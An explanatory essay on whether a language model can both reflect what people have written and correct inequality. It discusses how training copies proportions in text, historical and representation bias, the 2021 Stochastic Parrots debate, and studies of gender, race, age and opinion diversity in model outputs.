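# Can a model reflect what people have written and also correct inequality?

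## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and they train image generators in a similar way on pictures with captions. This material reflects the inequalities of the societies that produced it. Doctors in the stories are usually men, the photographs come mostly from rich countries, and some groups are insulted far more than others.

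A model that reproduces the record closely will repeat these patterns, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to move the model's outputs away from the record. Since 2021, computer scientists and philosophers have discussed this as a choice between two aims. That framing easily leads to the stronger claim that one model cannot both reflect the record faithfully and correct the inequalities in it.

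### How training copies proportions

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains next-word training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. Since "right", "around" and "back" can all complete the sentence, the model learns a probability for each possible word.

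Those probabilities tend towards the proportions in the training text. Suppose that "the doctor said that" occurs a hundred times, followed by "he" seventy times and "she" thirty times. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. If the model gives "he" a probability of p and "she" a probability of 1 − p, the penalty averages −(0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)). This average is 0.76 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 when p is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model away from both exaggerating the pattern and evening it out.

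*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) states the general result that lowering this penalty amounts to lowering the KL divergence between the data and the model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The data here is the training text, so the actual share of doctors who are women does not enter the formula. The training text also differs from everything people have written, because developers choose what to include. OpenAI, for example, filters out hate speech, adult content and spam before training starts.

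In practice the match is decent. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models with only this first stage of training are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, meaning that answers they give a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. This evidence comes from test questions, so it applies only by analogy to the sex a model gives an imagined doctor.

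Few members of the public use a model in this state. Developers first put it through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant with chosen behaviour. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT had learned some of the biases in its billions of training sentences, and that human reviewers then rated possible outputs under guidelines the company had written. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, which scores outputs and makes high-scoring ones more probable. Xie and colleagues point out that a word with a better score becomes more probable however rare it was in the data, and that repeated updates can turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty.

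As a result, models reflect what people have written less faithfully. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training. The tuned versions wrote less varied text and predicted human text less well, and the largest models changed most. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why next-word training produces calibrated models. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule it out. The damage can be partly reversed. Xie and colleagues gave a small model that had been through reinforcement learning another round of next-word training, which cut its average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034.

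So the assistants people talk to have already drifted from the written record, for reasons that may have nothing to do with inequality. This drift is not the same as correcting it. If raters slightly preferred sentences with "he", post-training could raise the share of "he" in the doctor example from seventy in a hundred to nearly a hundred, making the model both less faithful to the record and more unequal.

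### Historical bias and representation bias

In 2018, women led 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) asked whether an image search for "CEO" should show 5% women, but declined to answer. They wanted a range of stakeholders, including the people affected, to weigh the harms such a result could cause. They accepted that the decision might contradict the data even if the data reflected the world perfectly. They also noted that Google had recently changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

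The figure has changed since. Rogelberg (2026), in *If you take your foot off the pedal at all*, counts 56 companies run by women, about 11.2% of the list, up from 7.4% six years earlier. An engineer who wants the search to be "accurate" could therefore match the share in 2018, the share today, or the share among web photographs captioned "CEO", which may differ from both.

Suresh and Guttag use the example to define historical bias, an unwanted pattern that remains even when the world has been measured and sampled perfectly. Their revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), uses word embeddings as the example instead of chief executives. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words near one another when people use them in similar contexts. Embeddings made from a given decade's text reflect that decade's prejudices,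 placing "nurse" close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the scheme and illustrates historical bias with Amazon's hiring tool, which came to treat the word "women's" in an application as a predictor of rejection because its data came from a history of hiring men.

Representation bias, by contrast, arises when some people or texts are missing from the data or too scarce in it. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. About 45% of them came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on them did markedly worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom when the photograph came from Pakistan or India. Fair sampling does not always prevent this bias. If pregnant women make up 5% of the patients a medical model is meant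 to serve, a perfectly representative sample still gives it little data about them.

If the fault is representation bias, a developer who adds the missing photographs makes the classifier both more accurate about the world's pictures and less unequal between countries. Accuracy and equality conflict only under historical bias, where better sampling would still show that few chief executives are women.

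Suresh and Guttag also distinguish two kinds of harm a system can do, following earlier work by Solon Barocas and colleagues. Allocative harm lies in how jobs, loans or other goods are shared out, and representational harm in how a group is portrayed, for example by stereotype or omission. In their 2019 illustration, a search engine shows advertisements about criminal records more often beside African American names. The harm is allocative if lenders then turn down applicants with such names, but the stereotype is a representational harm even if no lender sees the advertisements. The image search for "CEO" mainly concerns portrayal, though a picture of who leads companies may also affect who gets hired to lead them.

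The philosophy paper *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) distinguishes descriptive accuracy, which means representing things as they are, from normative correctness, which means matching how things ought to be. A recording of a boss making sexist remarks is descriptively accurate if it captures the words, even though saying them was normatively incorrect. A model can be descriptively accurate about one subject and not another. For example, word embeddings place "woman" near "homemaker", which accurately reflects how people have used the words but not what they mean, since nothing in the meaning of "woman" involves keeping house.

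### The exchange of 2021

The two aims became the subject of open dispute in January 2021, over a paper due at a conference that March. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned that large models trained on web text absorb the views of dominant groups and much open hostility to everyone else. Much of their argument concerned who writes the text on the web. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Harassment makes the large platforms unwelcoming to some groups, and filters then remove some of the remaining text. The makers of one large corpus discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words,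 which Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue reduced the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people.

Bender and colleagues argued that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in British and American English training data than in the general population. A model picks up these views and may amplify them. Its text then reinforces stereotypes in readers and may enter the training data of the next model. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to choose deliberately what goes into a dataset, and to collect no more than they could document.

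This argument combines two complaints. The first is that web text misrepresents what people in general say and think. This is representation bias, and correcting it would make a model more faithful to human writing. The second is that ordinary language carries prejudice no matter whose writing is sampled. For example, people write "woman doctor" as though doctors were men by default. A faithful model of how people write has to include that habit, so correcting it does seem to make the model less faithful.

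In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural-language processing, endorsed most of the Stochastic Parrots paper but objected that it took one political position for granted, namely that a good model shows the world as its makers think it should be. He wrote that modelling language as people use it in a corpus was "at least as valid" an aim. His reasons were mostly practical. A filter for abusive text has to recognise slurs, scholars who study a society through its writings need a model that has kept that society's prejudices, and fiction is full of unpleasant speech. Where such language is unwelcome, Goldberg thought the remedy might belong in the application around the model, case by case. He also asked who gets to decide which expressions are harmful, given that groups differ about how the world should be.

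The disagreement is narrower than it first looked. The next day Goldberg added that the paper's section on harms could be read either as a rule for how every model must behave or as a list of risks for a careful user to weigh, and that most of his objection to its substance didn't apply on the second, milder reading. The text gives some support to each reading. The section on harms consists largely of conditionals (if a model produces such text, these harms may follow), but in the section on data, Bender and colleagues plainly tell developers to curate. Goldberg does seem wrong, though, to read the paper as demanding models trained without any slurs, because Bender and colleagues complain that crude word filters remove the writing in which marginalised groups reclaim them.

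A commenter on Goldberg's piece, who signed as Mark, made what may be the best point in the exchange. He broadly agreed that a model of language use should reflect actual use, but asked whether a model trained on raw web text does so. Web text is a skewed sample, and models can exaggerate the skews they learn. Deery and Bailey later set out a dilemma about removing bias, placing Goldberg and Bender's group on opposite sides. They also noted that the dispute is partly factual, because critics of web-trained models deny that these models are descriptively accurate.

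Later in 2021, Kirk, Jun and colleagues posed the question in its best-known form. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* compared the jobs that GPT-2 assigned to men and women with American labour statistics, and ended by asking whether language models "should reflect or correct for existing inequalities". They were sure that a model should not exaggerate occupational segregation, but otherwise left the question open. Their sense of "reflect" differs from Goldberg's, because they measured fidelity to the workforce rather than to a corpus.

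By 2024 the conflict was often noted. Silk (2024), in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*, wrote that the desire to combat bias "conflicts with our desire for accuracy", and worried that a search engine that showed many female chief executives would hide from the public how few there are. Like Kirk's group, he measured accuracy against the world. These writers described a choice or a tension, but none of them argued that a model could not do both. The impossibility claim has no single author and results from treating the "or" in "reflect or correct" as exclusive.

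### The argument laid out

Put as premises and a conclusion, the claim runs:

1. The record contains inequality.
2. A model is faithful only if it reproduces the record, inequality included.
3. A model corrects an inequality only if it does not reproduce it.
4. So no model is both faithful and corrective.

The conclusion follows if "reproduce" has the same sense throughout, but its sense can easily shift. A model might answer "about 11%" when a user asks what share of Fortune 500 companies are run by women, yet draw women half the time when a user asks for a picture of a chief executive. It then reports the inequality in its answer but does not repeat it in its pictures. A defender of the claim can reply that the pictures are unfaithful, which is true if each kind of output has to match the world separately. But the claim is then close to a tautology, because one set of pictures cannot show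 both the existing proportion and a different one.

The claim also has a strong and a weak version, which are easily confused. On the strong version, no model can do both, however well built. On the weak version, each gain in one aim means some loss in the other, as when the model with even odds on "he" and "she" incurs a higher training penalty. A single model that fully met both aims would refute the strong version. The weak version fails as a general rule if some change serves both aims, and adding the missing photographs to ImageNet seems to do so if the target is the world's pictures. The weak version is therefore most plausible when confined to historical bias.

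Hardly anyone disputes that the record contains inequality, but how much of it reaches a model's outputs is less clear. Only measurement can settle whether those outputs are as skewed as what people have written, more skewed, or less. The premise about fidelity is false if a model can learn the record without repeating it. How much the premise matters depends on whether it is ever right to repeat a pattern that is accurate but unjust. If it never is, a model that gives up fidelity loses nothing anyone should want. The premise about correction cannot be judged until someone defines correcting an inequality. It could mean showing women in half the pictures, or showing the true percentage with a note on its causes. The choice between these definitions depends partly on how biased and corrected outputs affect the people who see them.

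Whether the conclusion holds for every model is partly a mathematical question. There is also practical evidence about the weak version, from what happened when developers corrected their models. Laws matter because they may require accuracy, equality or both of a system. Anyone who drafts a fairness requirement has to say what the model should be faithful to. In the argument above, this is defined only as "the record".

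## Do models reflect what people have written?

A model could reflect at least four things. The first is its training data. The second is what people in general write, most of which never enters any training set. The third is the social world people write about, so that women make up the same share of the model's imagined doctors as of real ones. The fourth is the range of views and styles in people's writing, so that the model produces rare ones about as often as people do.

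A model can match one of these targets and miss the others. Suppose that in a country where 85% of nurses are women, a developer trains a model on a hundred published stories about nurses, and the nurse is a woman in 95 of them. If the model also writes about a woman 95% of the time, it matches its training data but overstates the real share. If people mention male nurses more often in letters and emails than in published stories, it also misrepresents what people write overall. And if its nurses are all kind and tired, and the women are all called Sarah, it lacks the stories' variety, even though it matches their proportion of women.

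Researchers test fidelity to the social world most often, probably because governments publish labour statistics and nobody has a census of human writing.

### The social world

In an early test in 2021, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-2 complete 396,000 sentences such as "The woman works as a ...". Some prompts added an ethnicity, a religion, a sexuality or a political affiliation, and others used a first name instead. They took the fifty most common jobs in the completions, found American labour statistics for 44 of them, and compared women's share of each job in the completions with their share in the 2019 statistics. Because they had prompted equally often for every group, they first reweighted the completions to match the make-up of the real workforce.

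Most of GPT-2's shares were close to the real ones, and its errors usually leaned towards an even split. On average, it overestimated women's share by 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they hold fewer than a quarter of the posts, and underestimated it by 6.5 points where they hold more than three quarters. In a few jobs, it erred in the opposite direction. For example, it underestimated women's share of couriers, bus drivers and photographers, and overestimated their share of social workers.

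The same completions look much more stereotyped when we count which jobs they gave women. Waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher made up 41% of the completions for women, whereas the five most common jobs among American women employ only 17% of them. Men's completions were also concentrated in a few jobs, but less so. Their top five jobs made up 24% of completions, compared with 14% of jobs held by American men.

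Both findings can be true because the share of nurses who are women differs from the share of women who are nurses. Suppose that 40 of every thousand women and 5 of every thousand men are nurses. In a population with equal numbers of each, women then make up 89% of nurses. Now suppose a model makes 110 of every thousand women nurses, which is roughly what GPT-2 did, and 20 of every thousand men (the figures for men are invented). Women's share of nurses drops to 85%, so nursing looks slightly less segregated, but nearly three times as many women are nurses as in reality because the model has raised the number of nurses of both sexes. An auditor who looked only at the make-up of each job would conclude that GPT-2 leans towards equality, while one who looked only at how women are distributed across jobs would conclude that it exaggerates stereotypes.

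GPT-2 was a plain text predictor without post-training. More recent models, which have had post-training, depart much further from the labour statistics, mostly by overrepresenting women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports on stories that ten models wrote about people in 106 occupations. The median occupation is 47% male in the American workforce, and about 57% male in people's own ratings of how male or female each job seems. In the stories, the median occupation was less than 20% male for every model and less than 10% for some, so the models match neither the workforce nor the public's stereotypes of it.

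The pattern for race is more complicated. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares the characters that four models invented for 41 occupations with American labour data. On average, White workers were underrepresented by about 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The underrepresentation of Black workers counts against reading this as a deliberate move away from a white default. The Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 points too high, so a group can be overrepresented and still appear in a stereotyped role.

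Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared models with ten official datasets and national surveys of the American population, covering income, health, drug use, education, crime and political views. They asked the model questions, such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and read off the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They also asked the model to state the probability itself. A score of 100 meant the model's distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the real one, and 0 meant it was no better than a guess made without any knowledge of the population.

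On questions that involved one characteristic of the person, such as age, the best models averaged 22 when they answered and 41 when they stated the probability. On questions that combined several characteristics, the best averages were 17 and 33. On a subset of these harder questions, a rule that used only the national average would have scored 46. The strongest models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, and current models may well do better. The difference between the two methods matters even if scores have improved, because it suggests that a model can report a proportion more accurately than its own answers reproduce it.

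Errors like these matter more for inequality because they don't always shrink the gaps between groups. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) write short stories about people. One prompt asked for a story about a white woman of 24 that mentioned her education, her income and whether she smoked marijuana every month. Another model extracted the facts from each story. Plečko then split the gaps between groups into parts and compared them with the same parts of the gaps in three national surveys, on drug use, diabetes and income. One part is the direct difference, which remains between people who are alike in age, sex, education, income and so on. Where the direct difference in the surveys put women or minorities at a disadvantage, the models exaggerated it in 15% to 44% of comparisons,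 depending on the model, and reversed it in 7% to 44%. In the rest they shrank it.

Two of Plečko's cases show that such errors can make groups look either more or less unequal than they are. Among otherwise similar Americans, Black and Hispanic people are 3.8 percentage points less likely than white people to smoke marijuana every month, but in stories by Google's Gemma 3 27B they were 4.3 points more likely. The model reproduced a stereotype that the survey contradicts, and moving it towards the survey would make it both more accurate and less unequal. Black and Hispanic Americans' direct risk of diabetes is 5.7 points higher than white Americans', but in the output of Qwen 3.5 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it was 1.8 points lower. That output looks more equal, but a doctor or health official who relied on it would overlook people who need care.

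### The training data

A model that misrepresents the world may still accurately reflect its training texts or pictures. The best-known evidence against this came from image generators, which seemed to show even fewer women in male-dominated jobs than their training pictures do. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined this for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and LAION, the collection of captioned web pictures it was trained on. The generator at first appeared to amplify the link between sex and occupation considerably, but much of the effect arose because the captions in the data often state a person's sex, whereas the prompts that researchers type leave it out.

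An invented example shows how this inflates the measurement. Suppose a collection holds 100 pictures of engineers, 30 of them women. The captions of 20 of the women say "female engineer", and every other caption just says "engineer". The prompt "engineer" then exactly matches the captions of 80 pictures, of which only 10 show women. If the generator copies the proportions in those 80 pictures, one engineer in eight will be a woman. The generator seems to have more than halved women's share of the whole collection, though it has kept their share of the pictures whose captions match the prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues allowed for such differences between captions and prompts, the amplification fell drastically.

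This partly answers the charge that the generator distorts its data, but the user still gets one woman in eight. It also means that fidelity to the training data is ambiguous when a prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out a detail the model must fill in. The generator can match the proportions in the whole collection or those in the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt, and these may differ a great deal.

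Writers tend to mention sex only when it is unexpected, which may also explain why GPT-2 understated how segregated jobs are by sex. Kirk and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that web text contains too many exceptional cases because people remark on a man who works as a secretary but not on a woman who does. Their prompts named the sex, so the relevant training sentences were those that mentioned it. The prompts for Stable Diffusion did not name the sex, so the relevant captions were those that left it out. If both explanations are right, this habit makes a model's output look more balanced when the prompt names a sex and less balanced when it does not.

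Researchers cannot make such comparisons for most commercial models, because developers rarely disclose what their training data contains or why they chose it, as Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) complain in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, however, released its language model OLMo 3 with the training data and a copy of the model from every stage of training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used these copies to track one bias through post-training. They had each copy write a story about a person with a given occupation and level of education, then used another model to identify the person's sex. The second model was correct for 90.5% of the stories in which the researchers knew the person's sex.

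In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, the original copy, which had no post-training, already wrote about women more often than labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of them. Post-training had three stages: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The odds of a woman were 2.3 times those of the original copy after the first stage, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. If the original copy wrote about a woman half the time, odds 3.1 times as high would mean about three times in four. Women remained no more common than in the workforce only in the most heavily male occupations. Occupations that were relatively male in the original copy's writing tended to stay that way compared with other occupations, even as women became more common overall.

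The example answers cannot explain this. Across the collection of about 2.1 million items, words for women and girls outnumber words for men and boys by only 7.7%. In the passages that mention the 15 occupations Gadhia and colleagues chose, the worker was more often a man for most of the occupations. So training on examples in which the workers were mostly men made the model write about women more often. The last stage, which used checkable tasks, increased the odds of the model writing about a woman again, though such tasks have no obvious connection with the sex of an imagined worker.

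The average gap between OLMo 3 and the workforce is probably larger in this sample than for occupations in general, because the 15 occupations included several in which most real workers are men but the original model preferred women, and none of the opposite kind. The analysis also left out the much larger body of text from the first stage of training. Gadhia's group cite Thaler and colleagues (2026), who found that an older OLMo model amplified the links between sex and occupation in its first-stage text, and that instruction tuning reduced the disparity without removing the stereotypes. But the direction of the change in OLMo 3 is clear at every stage, and it is contrary to the only data that Gadhia's group could identify as its cause.

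### What people write

Even a perfect copy of the training data might misrepresent human writing, because the data is only a sample. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) define a variety of language as a population of texts, identified by who produced them, in what setting and in what period. Twentieth-century Scottish novels by women are one variety, and the whole of English is another. Any collection of texts is a sample of some variety, but it may represent that variety poorly, as a few emails and transcribed conversations from Britain would represent British English.

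Grieve and colleagues argue that every language model is a model of some variety of language, whether or not its developers know which. Developers have usually described their data in phrases such as "a broad swath of internet data", which leave the variety undefined. What people write also depends on which people are meant, in which settings and when. Grieve and colleagues want developers to choose a target variety and sample its dialects in proportion. They expect this to reduce stereotypes and make models work better for people whose dialects the web under-represents. Their argument is theoretical, not experimental, but it turns the vague complaint that web text is unrepresentative into a claim that someone could test.

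Filters change the sample further. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a collection of web pages. Bender's group had criticised C4's filter for "bad" words. The word list came from a search engine, which used it to keep those words out of the suggestions shown as a user types. It includes "sex" as well as pornographic terms and slurs. Hiding a word from search suggestions does little harm, but removing every page that contains a listed word would also remove advice on sexual health.

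Klein and colleagues go further and advise developers to stop looking for a representative dataset. As humanities scholars, they are used to sources with permanent gaps. The archives of slavery, for instance, preserve very little of what enslaved people said or thought, and no sampling method can recover it. They recommend that developers describe the perspectives in a dataset instead of claiming that it has none. They are right that a complete record is unattainable, but that doesn't make all samples equally poor. Developers don't need a complete record of humanity to work out how to add the photographs that ImageNet lacked.

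A complete record of what people have published would still not be an accurate picture of the world. Age is the clearest example. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. On all five sites, women appear younger than men, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. In production and service jobs, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's images showed the men as older.

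The age gap between women and men comes partly from the choice of whom to show. Women on IMDb are on average 6.5 years younger than men. These are the celebrities' real ages, so neither make-up nor a viewer's misjudgement can explain the gap. The comparison with the census is rougher. The census does not publish age and sex together for single occupations, so Guilbeault and colleagues had to compare whole industries.

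They found the same association in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of the model that Kirk's group tested, the more strongly a social role was linked to men, the more strongly it was linked to age (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match). In 40,000 résumés that ChatGPT wrote for 54 occupations, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. When ChatGPT graded the résumés, it also gave older men better marks than women.

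If a developer adjusted such a model to match the census more closely, it would reflect online media less faithfully but would be both more accurate about the workforce and fairer to older women.

### The range of views and styles

A model can get every average right and still miss the variation around it. One way to check is to ask a model opinion-poll questions. Plečko and colleagues recount that Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023, using questions from a Pew Research Center panel of Americans to see whether models answered like any particular demographic group. Many similar studies have followed. The sociologists Nelson and Einhorn review them in *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* and report that the studies consistently find language models' answers clustered around a narrow range of positions, without the spread of opinion in real populations. This happens even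 when the researcher tells the model to answer as a member of a specific group.

Nelson and Einhorn connect this with a change in what models represent. Sociologists used to train word embeddings on the texts of one place and period, so that the model represented an identifiable point of view. In 2021, for example, Nelson trained embeddings on nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. In the model, both Black and white women were closer than men to words for domestic life, but Black women were closer to words for the economy and white women to words for high culture, as one would expect in a society built on slavery. A current language model combines texts from many communities, languages and centuries, and researchers cannot easily separate them. Nelson and Einhorn ask whether a model that "has encoded everyone's culture" can still represent the culture of anyone in particular.

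Restricting the training texts solves only part of the problem. Talkie-1930 is a language model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. When Nelson and Einhorn questioned it, its answers seemed closer to the views of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than to those of the years between the wars. They describe this finding as preliminary, and it rests on little more than a conversation with the model, but it is what one would expect from a collection in which older texts outnumber recent ones. Even a model that did reflect the views of 1930 would combine those of factory owners and factory workers.

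The narrowness most likely comes from post-training examples that cover a narrow range, which the model then adopts. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that in the Llama and Qwen families, larger models write with more variety of meaning than smaller ones before post-training and with less after it. Variety also fell as the number of post-training examples rose and as the models fitted those examples more closely. This explanation agrees with the earlier comparison of models before and after instruction tuning. Scale is less likely to be the main cause. Nelson and Einhorn discuss a hypothesis that large models converge on similar internal representations as they learn more tasks from more data, but if that were the main cause, larger models should be less varied even before post-training.

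How much variety a model's output loses in post-training depends partly on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 models from three versions of the OLMo 3 training process on 15 tasks. The loss lay in the models' parameters and was not caused by the models writing out their reasoning before answering. The same training method led to different losses depending on the data used in the earlier stages, so a developer who wanted a wider range of output could start with the data.

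Variety can also rise after post-training, and by more for some groups than others. When Gadhia and colleagues told OLMo 3 the sex of the person in the story, its stories about men were 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations more varied in content after every stage of post-training than the original model's. Stories about women were only about 0.3 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, and showed no statistically significant gain after the later ones. The original model continued an opening sentence while the later versions followed an instruction, which may account for some of the gain. This can't easily account for the difference between the sexes, because the prompts changed in the same way for both. Counting the women in the stories would miss this difference, because OLMo 3 came to write about women more often even though its stories about them gained less variety.

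The most discussed and most disputed evidence that models give a narrow range of answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as a request for a motto or a metaphor. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from each model and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

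Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are the wrong comparison, because any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and a vocabulary. For a fairer standard, they took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed the threshold of 0.8. The original effect is much smaller by this standard but still present, since the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured passed the threshold two to three times as often. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with unrelated answers as only a guide to the scale.

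Neither group compared the models with people, which is the most important objection concerning fidelity. The river appeared in 80.5% of the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, and in 90.2% of those in the original data. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. If four in five people would also choose the river, the models are copying human expression faithfully, including its lack of variety, but if only one in five would, the models have lost most of the range. Schaeffer's group tried to settle this with a small pilot, paying people online to write metaphors, but dropped it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers. As more people write with these systems, it becomes harder to observe how people write on their own, which is the standard a model is supposed to match.

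Models can still produce some of the missing range, but a user who types a plain request gets less varied answers. When Schaeffer's group told the models to answer as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, so the prompt spread the answers more evenly over ideas the models already used.

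### How faithful is a deployed model?

"Faithful" best describes models that have only learned to predict text, whose output few people will ever see. These models follow their training data fairly closely. GPT-2 came close to the American workforce in the make-up of its jobs, but was far off in how it distributed women across them. For the assistants that the public uses, the evidence does not show a close match with any of the four targets. They put too many women in most occupations to match the workforce, their answers vary too little to match the spread of opinion, and at least in OLMo 3, the preference for women does not come from the example answers used in post-training. Nobody has measured what people in general write, so it is unknown how far assistants differ from it.

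This evidence weakens a common defence of skewed outputs, that the model only reflects what people have written. The defence might be true of a particular output, but a developer who offers it should say which writing the model is meant to reflect and show how the output compares with it. A deployed assistant has already lost much of its fidelity to what people have written, so any further loss from a correction has to be measured from the model's present behaviour, not from a perfect copy. The argument that no model can be both faithful and corrective depends on the assumption that a model is faithful until someone corrects it.

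By this measure, some corrections would make models more accurate. Gemma's stories about marijuana would be more accurate if they stopped repeating the stereotype, and so would ChatGPT's résumés if the women in them were as old as the men. The share of women in the stories is a harder case. Ten models already write about women far more often than women appear in the workforce, so matching the workforce would mean writing about women less.

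## What would count as correcting an inequality?

When a model already writes about women far more often than the workforce would suggest, a developer could lower their share or raise it further, and call either change a correction. The word covers at least six aims. In rough order from the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. not exaggerating an existing gap;
2. not assuming a stereotype where the prompt leaves a detail open;
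3. matching each group's share of some population;
4. showing every group equally often;
5. treating individuals alike whatever their group;
6. redressing past exclusion.

### A story about a surgeon

*Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) collected 100-word stories about surgeons, doctors and nurses from four models, with about 500 stories per profession from each model. The surgeon was "she" in 36% of the surgeon stories from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 59% from Meta's Llama 2, 64% from Google's Gemini Pro and 80% from OpenAI's GPT-4. In US Census data for 2022, 18% of surgeons were women. These models are long out of date, but their stories show how far the six aims diverge.

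None of the four models made surgery look more male than it is. Image generators have made this error, which hardly anyone defends. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared two generators' pictures of doctors in 30 specialties with figures from NHS England, part of the British public health service. Men made up 82% of the doctors in the pictures but 47% of the real ones, and neither generator produced any female orthopaedic surgeons.

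A model can avoid assuming a stereotype by leaving the surgeon's sex unstated or by asking the user. Only 91 of the four models' 6,000 attempts lacked an identifiable pronoun. When Menz and colleagues asked for an "arrogant" or "impolite" surgeon, the share of "she" dropped below 12% in every model. A model may therefore make most surgeons women and still rely on a stereotype to choose which ones.

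To match a population, a developer first has to choose one. *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, reports that women hold 7.0% of American posts in orthopaedic surgery. In England, women make up 28.9% of consultants in paediatric surgery, according to the Royal College of Surgeons (RCS England). Women's share also varies by employer. RCS England's *Just 6% of surgeons working in private healthcare are women* (2026) puts it at 16.9% in the National Health Service and 6.2% in the five largest private hospital groups. It changes over time as well. ACGME (2026), the body that accredits specialist training in the United States, reports a 22.9% increase in women's representation in general surgery between 2008 and 2025.

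Since the request is for fiction, the comparison population could even be other fiction. Women are 29.6% of the doctors on American prime-time television, according to *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), but 39.2% of practising American physicians. Gadhia and colleagues used labour statistics only as a reference point and said that models need not match them.

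Aiming for equal shares of women and men seems to avoid the choice of which population to match. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) counts an occupation as equally represented when twelve of its stories are about women and twelve are about men. None of Menz's four models reached an equal split for surgeons. The same rule should apply to nurses, who were women in at least 98% of the stories, compared with 88% in the Census data. A developer who wants half the surgeons to be women but accepts that nearly all the nurses are women has an aim other than equal shares.

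Even a rule of equal shares depends on a reference population, as the example of race makes clear. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are 0.1% of American physicians, and white people are 55.8%. Few people would want a model to write about physicians from both groups equally often. Half seems a natural share for women because they are about half of the general population, so the rule in effect matches that population instead of the workforce.

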